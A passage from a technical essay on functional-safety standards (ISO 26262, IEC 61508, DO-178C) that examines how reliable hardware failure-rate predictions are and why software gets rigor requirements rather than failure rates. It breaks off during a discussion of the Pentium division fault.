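| Latent fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| Rate of random hardware failures that violate the safety goal | Under 100 FIT | Under 100 FIT | Under 10 FIT |

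The single-point fault metric resembles the safe failure fraction. It is the share of the safety-related hardware's failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that can cause the hazard by themselves, including those the car's self-checks miss. The latent fault metric is the share of this remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults. A latent fault goes unnoticed and does no harm until a second fault occurs, as when a memory checker fails.

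A design can meet the percentage targets and still exceed the FIT limit, or the reverse. A braking controller with 1,500 FIT of safety-related hardware and a single-point metric of 99% still has 15 FIT of failures that lead directly to the hazard, which is over the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. A small circuit with 20 FIT in total, 8 of them dangerous and unchecked, would meet that limit but score only 60% on the single-point metric.

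Ten FIT is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. In a fleet of a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, that rate would allow about four such failures a year for each hazard. A rate below 10 FIT falls in the SIL 4 range, but published comparisons usually place ASIL D beside SIL 3. ISO 26262 provides no official conversion between the two scales, which differ in that an ASIL grades the hazard and a SIL grades the protection against it.

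### What the number leaves out

Both standards exclude systematic failures from these metrics, as Rajaram (2020) notes in writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments. IEC 61508 grades protection against systematic failures separately, as systematic capability. Lundteigen and Rausand limit the whole function to the lowest SIL that any part of it meets, so a function with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 1 software qualifies only for SIL 1.

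Failure rates omit some problems that have nothing to do with software. Lundteigen points out that a perfectly reliable sensor is useless if it measures the wrong thing or is mounted where it cannot measure the tank level accurately.

Operating experience can correct a bad estimate. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the SIL that the risk analysis requires, the SIL that the designers claim, and the SIL that the installed system achieves. If operators find more stuck valves than expected, they recalculate the probability of failure and may test more often. More frequent testing shortens the time a failed valve goes unnoticed, but it does not make the valves more reliable or reveal a design fault that the tests never trigger.

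The overflow in the tank's controller is such a fault. Suppose the plant installs two identical controllers, either of which can close the valve, each with the failure rate of 100 FIT used earlier. With yearly tests and a β of 5%, the hardware calculation gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.00002, well inside SIL 4. If one pressure surge in fifty is fast enough to overflow the variable, both controllers will fail on that surge even with all their components working. The true probability is then about 0.02, roughly 900 times the calculated one.

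## Where hardware failure rates come from and how accurate they are

The calculations for the tank assumed a failure rate for each device. An engineer can look the rate up in a prediction handbook, calculate it from failures in service, or use the manufacturer's accelerated tests, which run parts under harsh conditions so that they fail sooner.

The best-known handbook is MIL-HDBK-217, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 1961. Its failure rates were originally for vacuum tubes, according to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015), an appendix to the US National Research Council's report on reliability growth. The 1965 edition gave one figure, 400 FIT, for every integrated circuit made on a single piece of silicon. Later editions made the rate depend on the circuit's complexity, but when engineers extrapolated the formula for 4-kilobit memory chips to 64 kilobits,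 they got a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

### A base rate and its multipliers

The handbook gives a constant failure rate for each type of part and multipliers for the conditions of use, all fitted to field records. *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024) works through the method for a small ceramic capacitor on a satellite's circuit card.

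| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2 FIT | Ceramic chip capacitor |
| Temperature | 2.655 | Runs at about 47 °C |
| Capacitance | 1.230 | 10 microfarads |
| Voltage | 1.072 | A quarter of the rated voltage |
| Quality | 0.1 | Commercial part that meets a car-industry standard |
| Environment | 0.5 | Spaceflight |
| Product | 0.35 FIT | |

The quality factor of 0.1 comes from ANSI/VITA 51.1, an industry supplement to the handbook. The handbook's own factor for a commercial capacitor would probably be 10, which would give 35 FIT for the same part in the same place. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from a judgment about supplier quality, which Kosinski and colleagues advise each organization to define for itself.

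The temperature factor usually follows the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for the speed of reactions:

factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up a given failure process. At 0.7 eV, heating a part from 55 to 85 °C multiplies its failure rate by 8. At 0.3 eV the multiplier is only 2.4, and at 0.08 eV, the handbook's value for one kind of resistor, it is 1.3. A designer deciding whether a cooling fan will prevent more failures than it adds therefore needs to know the activation energy fairly well. A part can also fail by several processes with different activation energies, so a single value for the part is only an approximation.

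### The handbooks in 2026

| Source | Latest edition | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-217 | Revision F, Notice 2 (1995) | Rates and multipliers for military electronics |
| Telcordia SR-332 | Issue 4 (2016) | The same for telecommunications equipment, with a way to add the user's own test and field data |
| Siemens SN 29500 | Separate parts, 2004 to 2016 | Expected rates for electronic and electrical components |
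| IEC 61709 | Third edition (2017) | Formulas for converting a rate from one set of conditions to another, but no rates |
| IEC TR 63162 | First edition (2025) | Rates at the reference conditions of IEC 61709 |
| FIDES | 2022 Edition A (English version 2023) | Rates and multipliers from French aerospace and defense companies |
| OREDA | Sixth edition (2015) | Failure records of oil and gas equipment, including valves and sensors |

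MIL-HDBK-217 is officially still in force. The US military revalidated it without new data in a one-page notice, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022). The US Navy began work on Revision G in 2007, and the trade magazine VITA Technologies reported that the team hoped to finish by the end of 2009. But EverySpec's 2026 catalogue page, *MIL-HDBK-217 Rev. E*, still lists no version newer than the 1995 notice. Peter and colleagues listed the Siemens standard as cancelled, but the software company Isograph lists a part of it that Siemens issued in November 2016.

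The handbooks can disagree widely. For one small transistor, Kosinski and colleagues calculate about 64 FIT with the original MIL-HDBK-217, 1.9 with Telcordia and 0.8 with MIL-HDBK-217 as amended by the VITA supplement. The IEC committee behind the newest set of rates is more optimistic, writing in *Electric components* (2025) that the values from its selected sources "do not appear to be so different" once the conditions are the same. Even if the handbooks agreed, that would be weak evidence of accuracy, since several of them are derived from MIL-HDBK-217.

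Unlike the others, FIDES puts a number on the quality of development work, which IEC 61508 does not do for systematic failures. FIDES multiplies a part's physical failure rate by one factor for the quality of the part's manufacture and another for how well the company specifies, designs, builds and maintains the finished product. An audit grades the company's process from 0 to 1, and the second factor is exp[2.079 × (1 − grade)], which ranges from 8 for the worst company to 1 for the best. This factor may be unreliable, because Gaonkar (2021), in *Assessment of FIDES Reliability Prediction Methodology*, objects that the method's subjective factors lead different analysts to different results for the same product.

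### Tests that end without a failure

Chip makers usually run a few hundred chips at about 125 °C for 1,000 hours and use the Arrhenius law to convert the result to normal temperatures. Often no chip fails, and the test then gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Manufacturers commonly quote this limit at 60% confidence, which means that if the true rate were at the limit, the test would have had a 40% chance of ending without a failure.

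Kosinski and colleagues describe a test that ran 150 memory chips for 720 hours, 50 each at 125, 135 and 150 °C. None failed. At an assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV, each hour at 125 °C counts as 156 hours at the chip's working temperature of 46 °C, and the whole test counts as 33.6 million chip-hours. The quoted rate of 27 FIT is −ln(0.4) divided by 33.6 million hours.

The test doesn't confirm the manufacturer's figure of 27 FIT, although Kosinski and colleagues treat the matching result as confirmation. When nothing fails, the result depends only on the amount of testing and the assumed energy, so 300 chips without a failure would have given 14 FIT. The test is decent evidence against a rate of 100 FIT, at which about 97% of such tests would have produced at least one failure, but it can't distinguish 27 FIT from 3 FIT.

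The larger uncertainty is in the assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV. If the true value were 0.3 eV, the same test would count as only 1.2 million chip-hours, and the quoted rate would rise from 27 to about 750 FIT. An engineer can't tell from this test which value is right, because estimating the activation energy requires failures at different temperatures. Heat also does not speed up every kind of failure, large chips heat unevenly in the oven, and many published results cover the silicon but not its package.

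The choice of source for failure rates can change the outcome of a safety calculation. For a made-up circuit card with 100 parts, Kosinski and colleagues get about 20,800 FIT from MIL-HDBK-217 alone and 190 FIT from a mix of newer sources, mostly manufacturers' tests. If every failure were dangerous and the card operated continuously, it would miss even SIL 1 at the higher rate but fall in SIL 2 at the lower one. Four copies of one interface chip make up 92% of the higher figure. The chip is assumed to have 200,000 gates, far more than the handbook's complexity table covers, so the calculation extrapolates from the table and gets almost 4,800 FIT per chip. The manufacturer gave a figure of 31 FIT by telephone. Without those four chips, the two totals still differ by a factor of 19.

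### Records from service

IEC guidance prefers the user's own failure data, then the manufacturer's, and handbook values last. Kosinski and colleagues also rank records from orbit highest, because they come from real equipment in its real surroundings.

These records are also incomplete. A satellite operator may know that a box failed without knowing which of its parts did. Manufacturers learn only of failures customers report, and some publish only the last five years of data, which can hide earlier problems. Large collections help with rare failures, but they mix old and new technology. The *Electronic Parts Reliability Data* collection of 2024 has over 1.2 million records, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that outliers among them distort its averages.

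Applying field data to a different environment may also require a conversion factor from a handbook. One resistor maker quotes a failure rate of 0.1 FIT, based on the number of its resistors in cars and the defects that customers reported. To apply this rate to a satellite, Kosinski and colleagues divide it by 5.4, a factor from a 1993 engineering manual, and get 0.019 FIT, though the second digit means very little.

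### Predictions against results

Peter and colleagues collected comparisons between handbook predictions and the mean time between failures that users or testers observed. In the following table, a ratio above 1 means the equipment was more reliable than predicted.

| Comparison | Sample | Observed time divided by predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, computer parts and avionics, mostly from 1991 and 1994 | 14 products | 0.54 to 12.2 |
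| Army field radios, tested in 1987 | 9 vendors' models | 0.03 to 3.0 |
| US defense systems, surveyed in 2013 | Systems with purely handbook-based predictions | 0.005 to 0.83 |

Twelve of the 14 products in the top row did better than predicted. Peter and colleagues write that the office computers among them outperformed predictions by three orders of magnitude, but their figures give ratios of 7.5 and 11.8. The defense systems all did worse than predicted, in one case by a factor of 218. Critics of the handbook selected these cases from the literature, so the table shows how large the errors can be but not their typical size.

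The defense systems fell short of their predictions partly because the handbook predicts only failures of parts, whereas users count every breakdown, including those from design, manufacturing and software. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys from the 1990s in which parts caused 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. If parts cause 22% of failures, a perfect prediction of part failures would still overstate the time between breakdowns by a factor of 4.5, which is far less than 218. If the counts in the top row also included every cause, the handbook's rates for the parts alone were even more pessimistic than the ratios suggest.

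None of these studies separates random from systematic failures, so they can't directly test the random failure rate used in a SIL calculation. The newer methods have been tested even less. Kosinski and colleagues leave to future work a comparison of the old and new predictions with a satellite program's actual record.

### Is the failure rate constant?

Almost all of these sources assume a constant failure rate, as on the flat stretch of the bathtub curve. Peter and colleagues think this assumption invalidates the whole approach. They cite transistors whose failure rate rises with time under heat and strong electric fields, and solder joints, which mostly fail from fatigue caused by repeated warming and cooling. They also cite semiconductor tests from 1971 in which the failure rate kept falling for many thousands of hours. Defenders of the constant rate responded by lengthening the early-failure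 period, to 10,000 hours in the telecommunications handbook and 100,000 hours in the automotive one. The automotive figure is more than 11 years of continuous operation, which leaves little time for the constant-rate period.

Gaonkar, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Assessment of Validity of the Bathtub Model Hazard Rate Trends*, reach a similar conclusion about electronics in general. Most of these critics work at one University of Maryland center, which promotes a competing approach that models each physical failure process separately. Kosinski and colleagues, however, report that wear-out has historically not been a problem for electronic parts, even on 15-year satellite missions, though they advise checking newer technologies.

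A bad production batch can make a group's failure rate fall over time even if each part's own rate stays constant. Suppose that 95% of a company's transmitters have a failure rate of 100 FIT and the other 5%, from a bad batch, have a rate of 10,000 FIT. The group's average rate starts at 595 FIT. After ten years, more than half of the bad transmitters have failed, and the survivors average about 310 FIT.

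For a single transmitter, the change in failure rate hardly matters. Using the starting rate for all ten years would give an error of less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the errors in the table. Slow change is acceptable in a safety function that is tested every year, as long as someone updates the rate. Assuming a constant rate therefore seems a smaller problem than Peter and colleagues suggest, at least for equipment that plants replace before it wears out.

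Redundancy changes this, because the chance that two transmitters have both failed depends on the square of the failure rate. The few plants with two bad transmitters therefore account for most of the average. If every plant buys its pair from the same batch, the average probability that both have failed is more than ten times what the 595 FIT figure implies. An engineer who knows only the average rate cannot see this increase and has to rely on the beta factor, which may or may not be large enough to cover it.

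### Comparing designs

Defenders of MIL-HDBK-217 do not claim that its failure rates are accurate. Peter and colleagues quote one proponent who admitted in 1990 that the handbook "is not intended to predict field reliability". One of its stated purposes is to give a common basis for comparing competing designs. If every rate is ten times too high, the better of two designs still gets the lower total. The cover of the 1991 edition, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), carries a warning not to cite the handbook as a requirement.

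The nine army radios allow a rough test of this argument. The vendors' predictions ranged from 811 to 3,080 hours between failures, and the observed times ranged from 51 to 6,903. Vendors predicted 2,000 hours for two of the models, but one ran 624 hours between failures and the other 51. Peter and colleagues conclude that the predictions could not be used to rank the radios.

The figures are slightly more favorable than that. The radio predicted to be most reliable came second in the test, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed times is about 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With only nine radios, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. The 2013 survey of defense systems also used rank correlation and found that handbook predictions could not support comparisons between systems.

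Both tests compare different systems, often from different companies, and the handbook largely ignores their design and manufacturing quality. The defense is more plausible when a designer compares two versions of one company's circuit to see whether removing 20 capacitors or lowering the temperature would reduce the failure rate more. Even then, the answer depends on the activation energy. The defense does not apply to a SIL, because IEC 61508 compares the calculated failure rate with a fixed limit, so an error that is the same for every design still matters.

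### Uncertain data in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 allows failure rates from recognized industry sources or from experience with the same equipment in a similar environment, with preference for data from the site itself. A note in the 2010 hardware volume recommends a confidence level of at least 70% for any failure rate, compared with 90% under Route 2H. A higher confidence level means using a higher rate: for the 150 memory chips, the rate is 27 FIT at 60% confidence, 36 FIT at 70% and 68 FIT at 90%.

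At any confidence level, these margins account only for chance variation in a small sample, not for the possibility that the test conditions, the conversion factor or the supplier's quality grade was wrong. For the memory chip, moving from 60% to 90% confidence multiplies the failure rate by 2.5, while replacing the assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV with 0.3 eV multiplies it by 27.

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has revised its standard for reliability predictions, IEEE 1413. According to CALCE's announcement, *Publication of IEEE Std 1413-2026*, the standard requires analysts to document their data sources, assumptions and uncertainties so that users can judge the result, but it does not prescribe a prediction method. A guide to choosing among methods should follow in 2027. Documentation would at least let a buyer see that a figure of 27 FIT came from a test without failures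 and an assumed activation energy of 0.7 eV.

Each SIL covers a factor of ten, and errors of that size are common in the comparisons above. Hardware failure rates are thus much less exact than their place in the standards suggests, but the best of them come from records of the same equipment under the same conditions, which no handbook provides. The plant that found 26 stuck valves in 1,000 valve-years has a rate of 3.0 per million hours, with a 90% upper confidence limit of only 3.9. If the valves, the fluid and the maintenance stay the same, the next ten years should be much like the last ten. The plant cannot build up a similar record for the overflow in its controllers, because the owner would correct every copy after the first accident. A new chip that has never failed in a test is more like the controller's program than the valves, because its failure rate is mostly an assumption about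 activation energy. The standards still allow an engineer to use that rate in the calculation, but they require no failure rate for the program.

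## Why software gets rigor requirements instead of a failure rate

Instead of a failure rate, IEC 61508 gives software developers lists of techniques. Part 3, its software volume, rates each technique for each SIL. These ratings concern the verification of code:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | – | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
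| Probabilistic testing | – | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Software complexity metrics | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A dash means there is no recommendation for or against a technique. A developer who skips a highly recommended technique has to explain why. Static analysis examines code without running it, dynamic analysis runs it, and formal proof shows mathematically that the code meets its specification. Probabilistic testing runs the program on random inputs in the proportions expected in service.

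A static analyzer that checks the range of every variable would probably catch the overflow in the tank's controller. At SIL 2 and above, the developer would need a good reason not to run one. At SIL 1, the developer has more freedom to skip it, and tests with slowly rising pressure would miss the fault.

The result of this work is the software's systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, explains that an element with SC 3 can serve in a SIL 3 safety function and one with SC 2 cannot. Developers can claim a higher grade if they used more of the techniques. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right", because code written in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language designed for proof, and compiled with verified compilers deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised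 contractor. But the standard's requirements mostly concern whether a team used a technique, not how or why. It is also unclear whether a team has used "formal methods" if it draws its design in UML, a diagram notation without a single precise meaning, and uses a tool to turn the diagrams into C code.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets objectives and leaves the choice of technique more open. The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for Levels A to D, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the frequencies that regulators associate with the three most serious effects.

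| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable frequency per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 |
| E | None | – | None |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, while the tolerable frequency of failure falls by a factor of 100. The extra work is greater than that count suggests, because Level A tests must, for example, show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes many more test cases. But the list of objectives doesn't show that this work makes failures 100 times less frequent.

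DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

### Four premises

Neither standard sets out a complete argument for replacing a number with rigor. The usual reasoning has four premises:

1. Software does not wear out.
2. Nobody knows which faults remain in a finished program, so nobody can estimate its failure rate before use.
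3. Disciplined development removes faults.
4. Each step up in discipline removes enough additional faults to match the stricter target for the hardware.

Daniels and Tudor defend the claim about wear by pointing out that software has no corrosion, fatigue or fungus, and no variation in manufacture. That is true, but it rules out only one source of failure. The overflow needs no wear to leave the valve open on one surge in fifty. (Whether anyone may call that a failure probability is a separate dispute, in which Littlewood and Strigini also oppose Daniels and Tudor.)

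Whether anyone can estimate the failure rate before use depends on how low the target is. For catastrophic aircraft failures, the target is one per billion hours, or one in 114,000 years of operation by a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that no one can demonstrate such a figure in advance. But the main software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, only had to meet a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The premise that the rate can't be estimated before use is therefore right for the strictest targets but wrong for many modest ones. Yet probabilistic testing is most strongly recommended at SIL 4, where it is least able to show that software meets the target, and has no recommendation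 at SIL 1, where a few dozen demands without a failure would be enough.

The claim that discipline removes faults has better support. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) summarizes static analyses of British military avionics programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. The analysts counted anything they found wrong with the code as an anomaly, and only about 1% of anomalies had implications for safety. C programs averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, Ada programs 25 and SPARK programs 4. Different teams wrote these programs for different purposes, so some of the gap may reflect the teams rather than the languages. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, the company behind the language, reports larger gaps for one aircraft, with a tenfold drop from C to Ada and another from Ada to SPARK.

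A 2018 Warwick University trial gave a less clear result. As Daniels and Tudor describe it, the organizers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Three people searched for them independently, one by ordinary review, one with a commercial checking tool and one with a tool based on formal methods. All three found all 48. The formal tool, which Tudor's company makes, also found an error nobody had planted and typically cut the time by 60 to 80%. On this evidence, the more rigorous method mainly saved labor, though errors in six functions may be easier to find than those that survive in a large program.

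### Comparing one level with the next

The last premise requires a particular amount of improvement at each level, so evidence that discipline helps is not enough to support it. The nearest thing to a direct test comes from the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft. Static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code, according to German, who concludes that even extensive testing is no substitute for static analysis.

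In *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) calls that analysis flawed. Daniels led one of the teams that examined the code, and recalls that the schedule forced them to examine it before most of it had been tested. In the worst C program, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, the design didn't match the requirements and the code didn't match the design. According to the Praxis brochure, however, the analysis followed certification and found significant safety-critical errors in Level A code. Daniels had first-hand knowledge but was writing many years later, and the brochure was advertising, so neither account is conclusive.

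The timing matters because much of the difference between the two levels is in the testing. If Daniels is right, the analysts compared the levels before the extra tests could have had any effect, so equal anomaly rates are not surprising. If Praxis is right, the extra tests did not noticeably reduce the number of anomalies. Even then, the small share of anomalies that affect safety could have differed between the levels without changing the total much. Either way, the comparison covers only one aircraft and two neighboring levels, and it counts anomalies rather than failures in flight.

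Little other data is public. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), a paper on the previous edition of the aircraft standard, found no published defect rate for Level A and no published evidence of a difference between any of the levels. Daniels proposed an experiment with existing open-source software. One team would verify it to Level D, while another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage.

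McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accident rates because many other factors affect safety, including the engineers' skill. McDermid would instead examine, starting with a review by experts, whether the requirements at each higher level remove more sources of doubt about the software. McDermid speculates that the European standard for railway software might fail this test because of how its requirements are written. Such a review could show that a scale of levels is badly designed, but it couldn't show that a well-designed one delivers a tenfold improvement per step.

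### What a SIL means for software

The missing evidence matters because a SIL is more than a label for a set of methods. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time. It defines software safety integrity as the part that concerns dangerous systematic failures due to software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that the standard is inconsistent, because software takes on the SIL of the safety function, and with it a reliability requirement, but the standard never requires anyone to demonstrate that reliability.

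Suppose the tank's shutdown function needs SIL 2, meaning it must fail on fewer than one demand in 100, and the hardware accounts for a probability of 0.006. The software may then add no more than about 0.004, or one failure in 250 demands, but no one has to show that it stays below this limit. The hardware could account for 0.0099 and still pass, leaving only about 0.0001 for the software. Ladkin and Littlewood think that demonstrating the software's share should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately.

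According to Bishop's *SILs and Software* (2005), Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, introduced integrity levels as an alternative to probabilities for systematic failures. IEC 61508 later attached failure-rate bands to the levels, so a SIL became both a target for the safety function and a label for a set of software methods. Bishop sees no technical basis for the link between the two.

Bishop proposes to supply one by setting a limit on the number of dangerous faults. Suppose testers run a program for T hours under the conditions it will meet in service, and programmers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate φ escapes detection with probability exp(−φT), so on average it contributes φ·exp(−φT) to the failure rate after testing. This contribution is largest when φ = 1/T. Faults that cause more frequent failures almost always show up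 in the tests, and rarer ones do less harm. If the program starts the tests with N faults, its failure rate λ afterwards therefore has an upper limit:

λ ≤ N/(eT)

Here e is about 2.718. With 10,000 hours of testing, the SIL bands for continuous operation translate into these limits:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, upper limit | Expected dangerous faults at the start of testing, at most | Chance of no dangerous fault, at least |
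|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

An expected number of 0.0027 means that about three programs in 1,000 would contain a dangerous fault. Each higher level requires developers to reduce that number tenfold. Static analysis and dynamic testing have the same rating from SIL 2 to SIL 4, so unless developers apply them more thoroughly at higher levels, the whole hundredfold reduction between those levels would have to come from other techniques.

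Even if every technique works as well as its supporters hope, a fixed list of techniques also can't guarantee a fixed failure rate, because larger programs tend to contain more faults. According to Bishop, good commercial practice leaves about three faults per thousand lines, or about 3,000 in a program of a million lines. The technique tables make the same recommendations regardless of program size.

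Bishop applies the method to a real project that followed a SIL 1 process and had 200,000 lines of new code. Developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend of discoveries suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained when the final tests began. After 1,060 hours of those tests, the formula gives a mean time between dangerous failures of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which fits the formula but is far too short to show SIL 1. Other safeguards around the equipment made this acceptable.

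A program of 10,000 lines might start its final tests with only 0.05 dangerous faults on average, which Bishop considers good enough for SIL 1. That is correct for 10,000 hours of testing, but with this project's 1,060 hours, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still slightly outside SIL 1.

Bishop's data show that a team can follow the recommended process and still be unable to support the failure rate that goes with its SIL. The data come from one anonymous project at one level, so they can't show how much a SIL 2 or SIL 3 process would have improved that project.

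### Confidence that a program has no faults

Rushby finds a similar "conundrum" in aviation. Regulators limit how often each kind of failure may occur, but DO-178's objectives concern correctness, and it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

Rushby and colleagues suggest that additional assurance work increases confidence that the program has no relevant faults at all. A program without faults never fails, so:

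P(failure on a demand) = P(program is faulty) × P(failure on a demand if it is faulty)

If there is a 99% chance that a program is free of faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, however many flights the fleet makes. With a constant failure rate, the chance of avoiding failure keeps shrinking as flights accumulate. Estimating the probability that software is fault-free is therefore attractive for aircraft, where regulators want no catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type.

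The approach replaces the unknown failure rate with the probability that the software is free of faults, which is also unknown. For a first estimate, Rushby and colleagues proposed in 2014 asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail from the kind of fault those objectives address. The answers would depend heavily on the certifiers' judgment. They also proposed counting how many such systems have never failed in service.

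In 2011, Rushby roughly estimated how many Level A programs are faulty. Software had caused no aircraft crashes, but several incidents suggested a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. If extensive testing ensures that even a faulty program has less than a 10⁻³ chance of failing, then about one Level A program in 10,000 would be faulty. Rushby admits to "cutting a lot of corners", including ignoring the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. The estimate mainly shows how much of software's good record might be due to testing, for which DO-178 gives developers no numerical credit.

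### The service record of aircraft software

Daniels and Tudor think the service record is enough to show that meeting the objectives of DO-178B or DO-178C has been sufficient. By their count, there were 27,012 commercial jets in service, and in nearly 30 years no passenger flight had ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed to either standard failed to meet its requirements. They recommend formal methods, supported by tests and simulation, as a way to show that software is safe before it enters service.

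The record leaves out software that met bad requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because its software, as specified, delayed the braking devices until both main wheels carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor discuss these accidents and conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements. That is a fair defense of DO-178C, which aims to make software match its requirements. But IEC 61508 also counts a wrong requirement as a systematic fault, so the record covers only some of the failures that rigor is supposed to prevent.

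Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is "extraordinarily impressive", but reply that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself an informal statistical argument, made by critics who reject statistical arguments about software. They also distinguish confidence after massive use from confidence before a new aircraft enters service. To justify the second from past experience, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most earlier systems actually achieved 10⁻⁹ and that complying with the standard was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next system will achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini would welcome even a rough estimate, but expect it to leave too high a chance of catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type until tests and flights add evidence.

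A fleet of 27,000 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies about 81 million hours a year. If all of them carried one program that caused a crash once per billion hours, it would cause a crash about every 12 years. But different aircraft types carry different programs, so each program has far fewer hours of experience, too few to distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from a considerably worse one.

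It is also hard to tell how much the standard contributes to safety. In the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway note that careful developers might both follow the standard and produce safe software, without the first causing the second. Some participants at their 2014 workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe systems without the standards. Rushby mentions other possible causes of safety, such as long experience in a few companies and thorough investigation of every accident, and worries that outsourcing is weakening some of them.

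A count of lost aircraft is especially poor evidence that more rigor means fewer failures. Regulators assign software to Levels B, C and D because its failure should not destroy the aircraft, so the count would be the same whether this software failed far more often than Level A software or just as often.

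## Design faults in complex chips

Engineers use a hardware description language, such as Verilog or VHDL, to write what a digital chip's circuits should do, and software tools turn the description into a layout of transistors. If the tank's controller were such a chip, an engineer could give the pressure difference too few bits and build the same overflow into the hardware.

Some chips contain a small processor whose built-in program does a job that fixed logic could also do. A mistake in either the program or the fixed logic is a systematic fault, but under IEC 61508 the program has to follow the software volume, while fixed logic has to follow the hardware volume. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) raises the question of whether a hardware description is itself software. The answer makes little practical difference because the developer does the same tasks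 either way.

### The Pentium division fault

The best-known fault of this kind was in the Pentium processor, which Intel released in 1993. The Pentium's division method produced two binary digits of the answer per step, twice as many as its predecessor's. At each step, it took a value between −2 and 2 from a table of 2,048 entries, based on the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder. The value could be slightly wrong because the next step would correct for it. But five entries held 0 instead of 2, and the method can't recover from an error that large.

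Shirriff, in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), reconstructed the table by examining the chip under a microscope. To save time, the chip adds up only the leading bits of the remainder when it looks up an entry, so it sometimes lands one entry too low. The designers had to allow for this when they set the table's boundaries, and Shirriff concludes that they used the wrong line for one of them. This left out 16 entries, though 11 of the omissions were harmless. *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's official explanation that a script for loading the table into the circuit had omitted a few entries. Shirriff doubts this because the gaps follow a mathematical boundary, but both explanations describe the kind of mistake that programmers make.

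Intel's testers had found the Pentium's division fault by June 1994, and the company corrected the design without announcing it. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed that three Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered every owner a new chip, at a cost of $475 million.

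Anyone could check for the fault with a spreadsheet by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying the result by 3,145,727. This should return the original number, but a flawed Pentium returned 4,195,579 every time.

### How often would a user meet it?

Intel published its estimate in a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). IBM Research (1994) answered it two weeks later.

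| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
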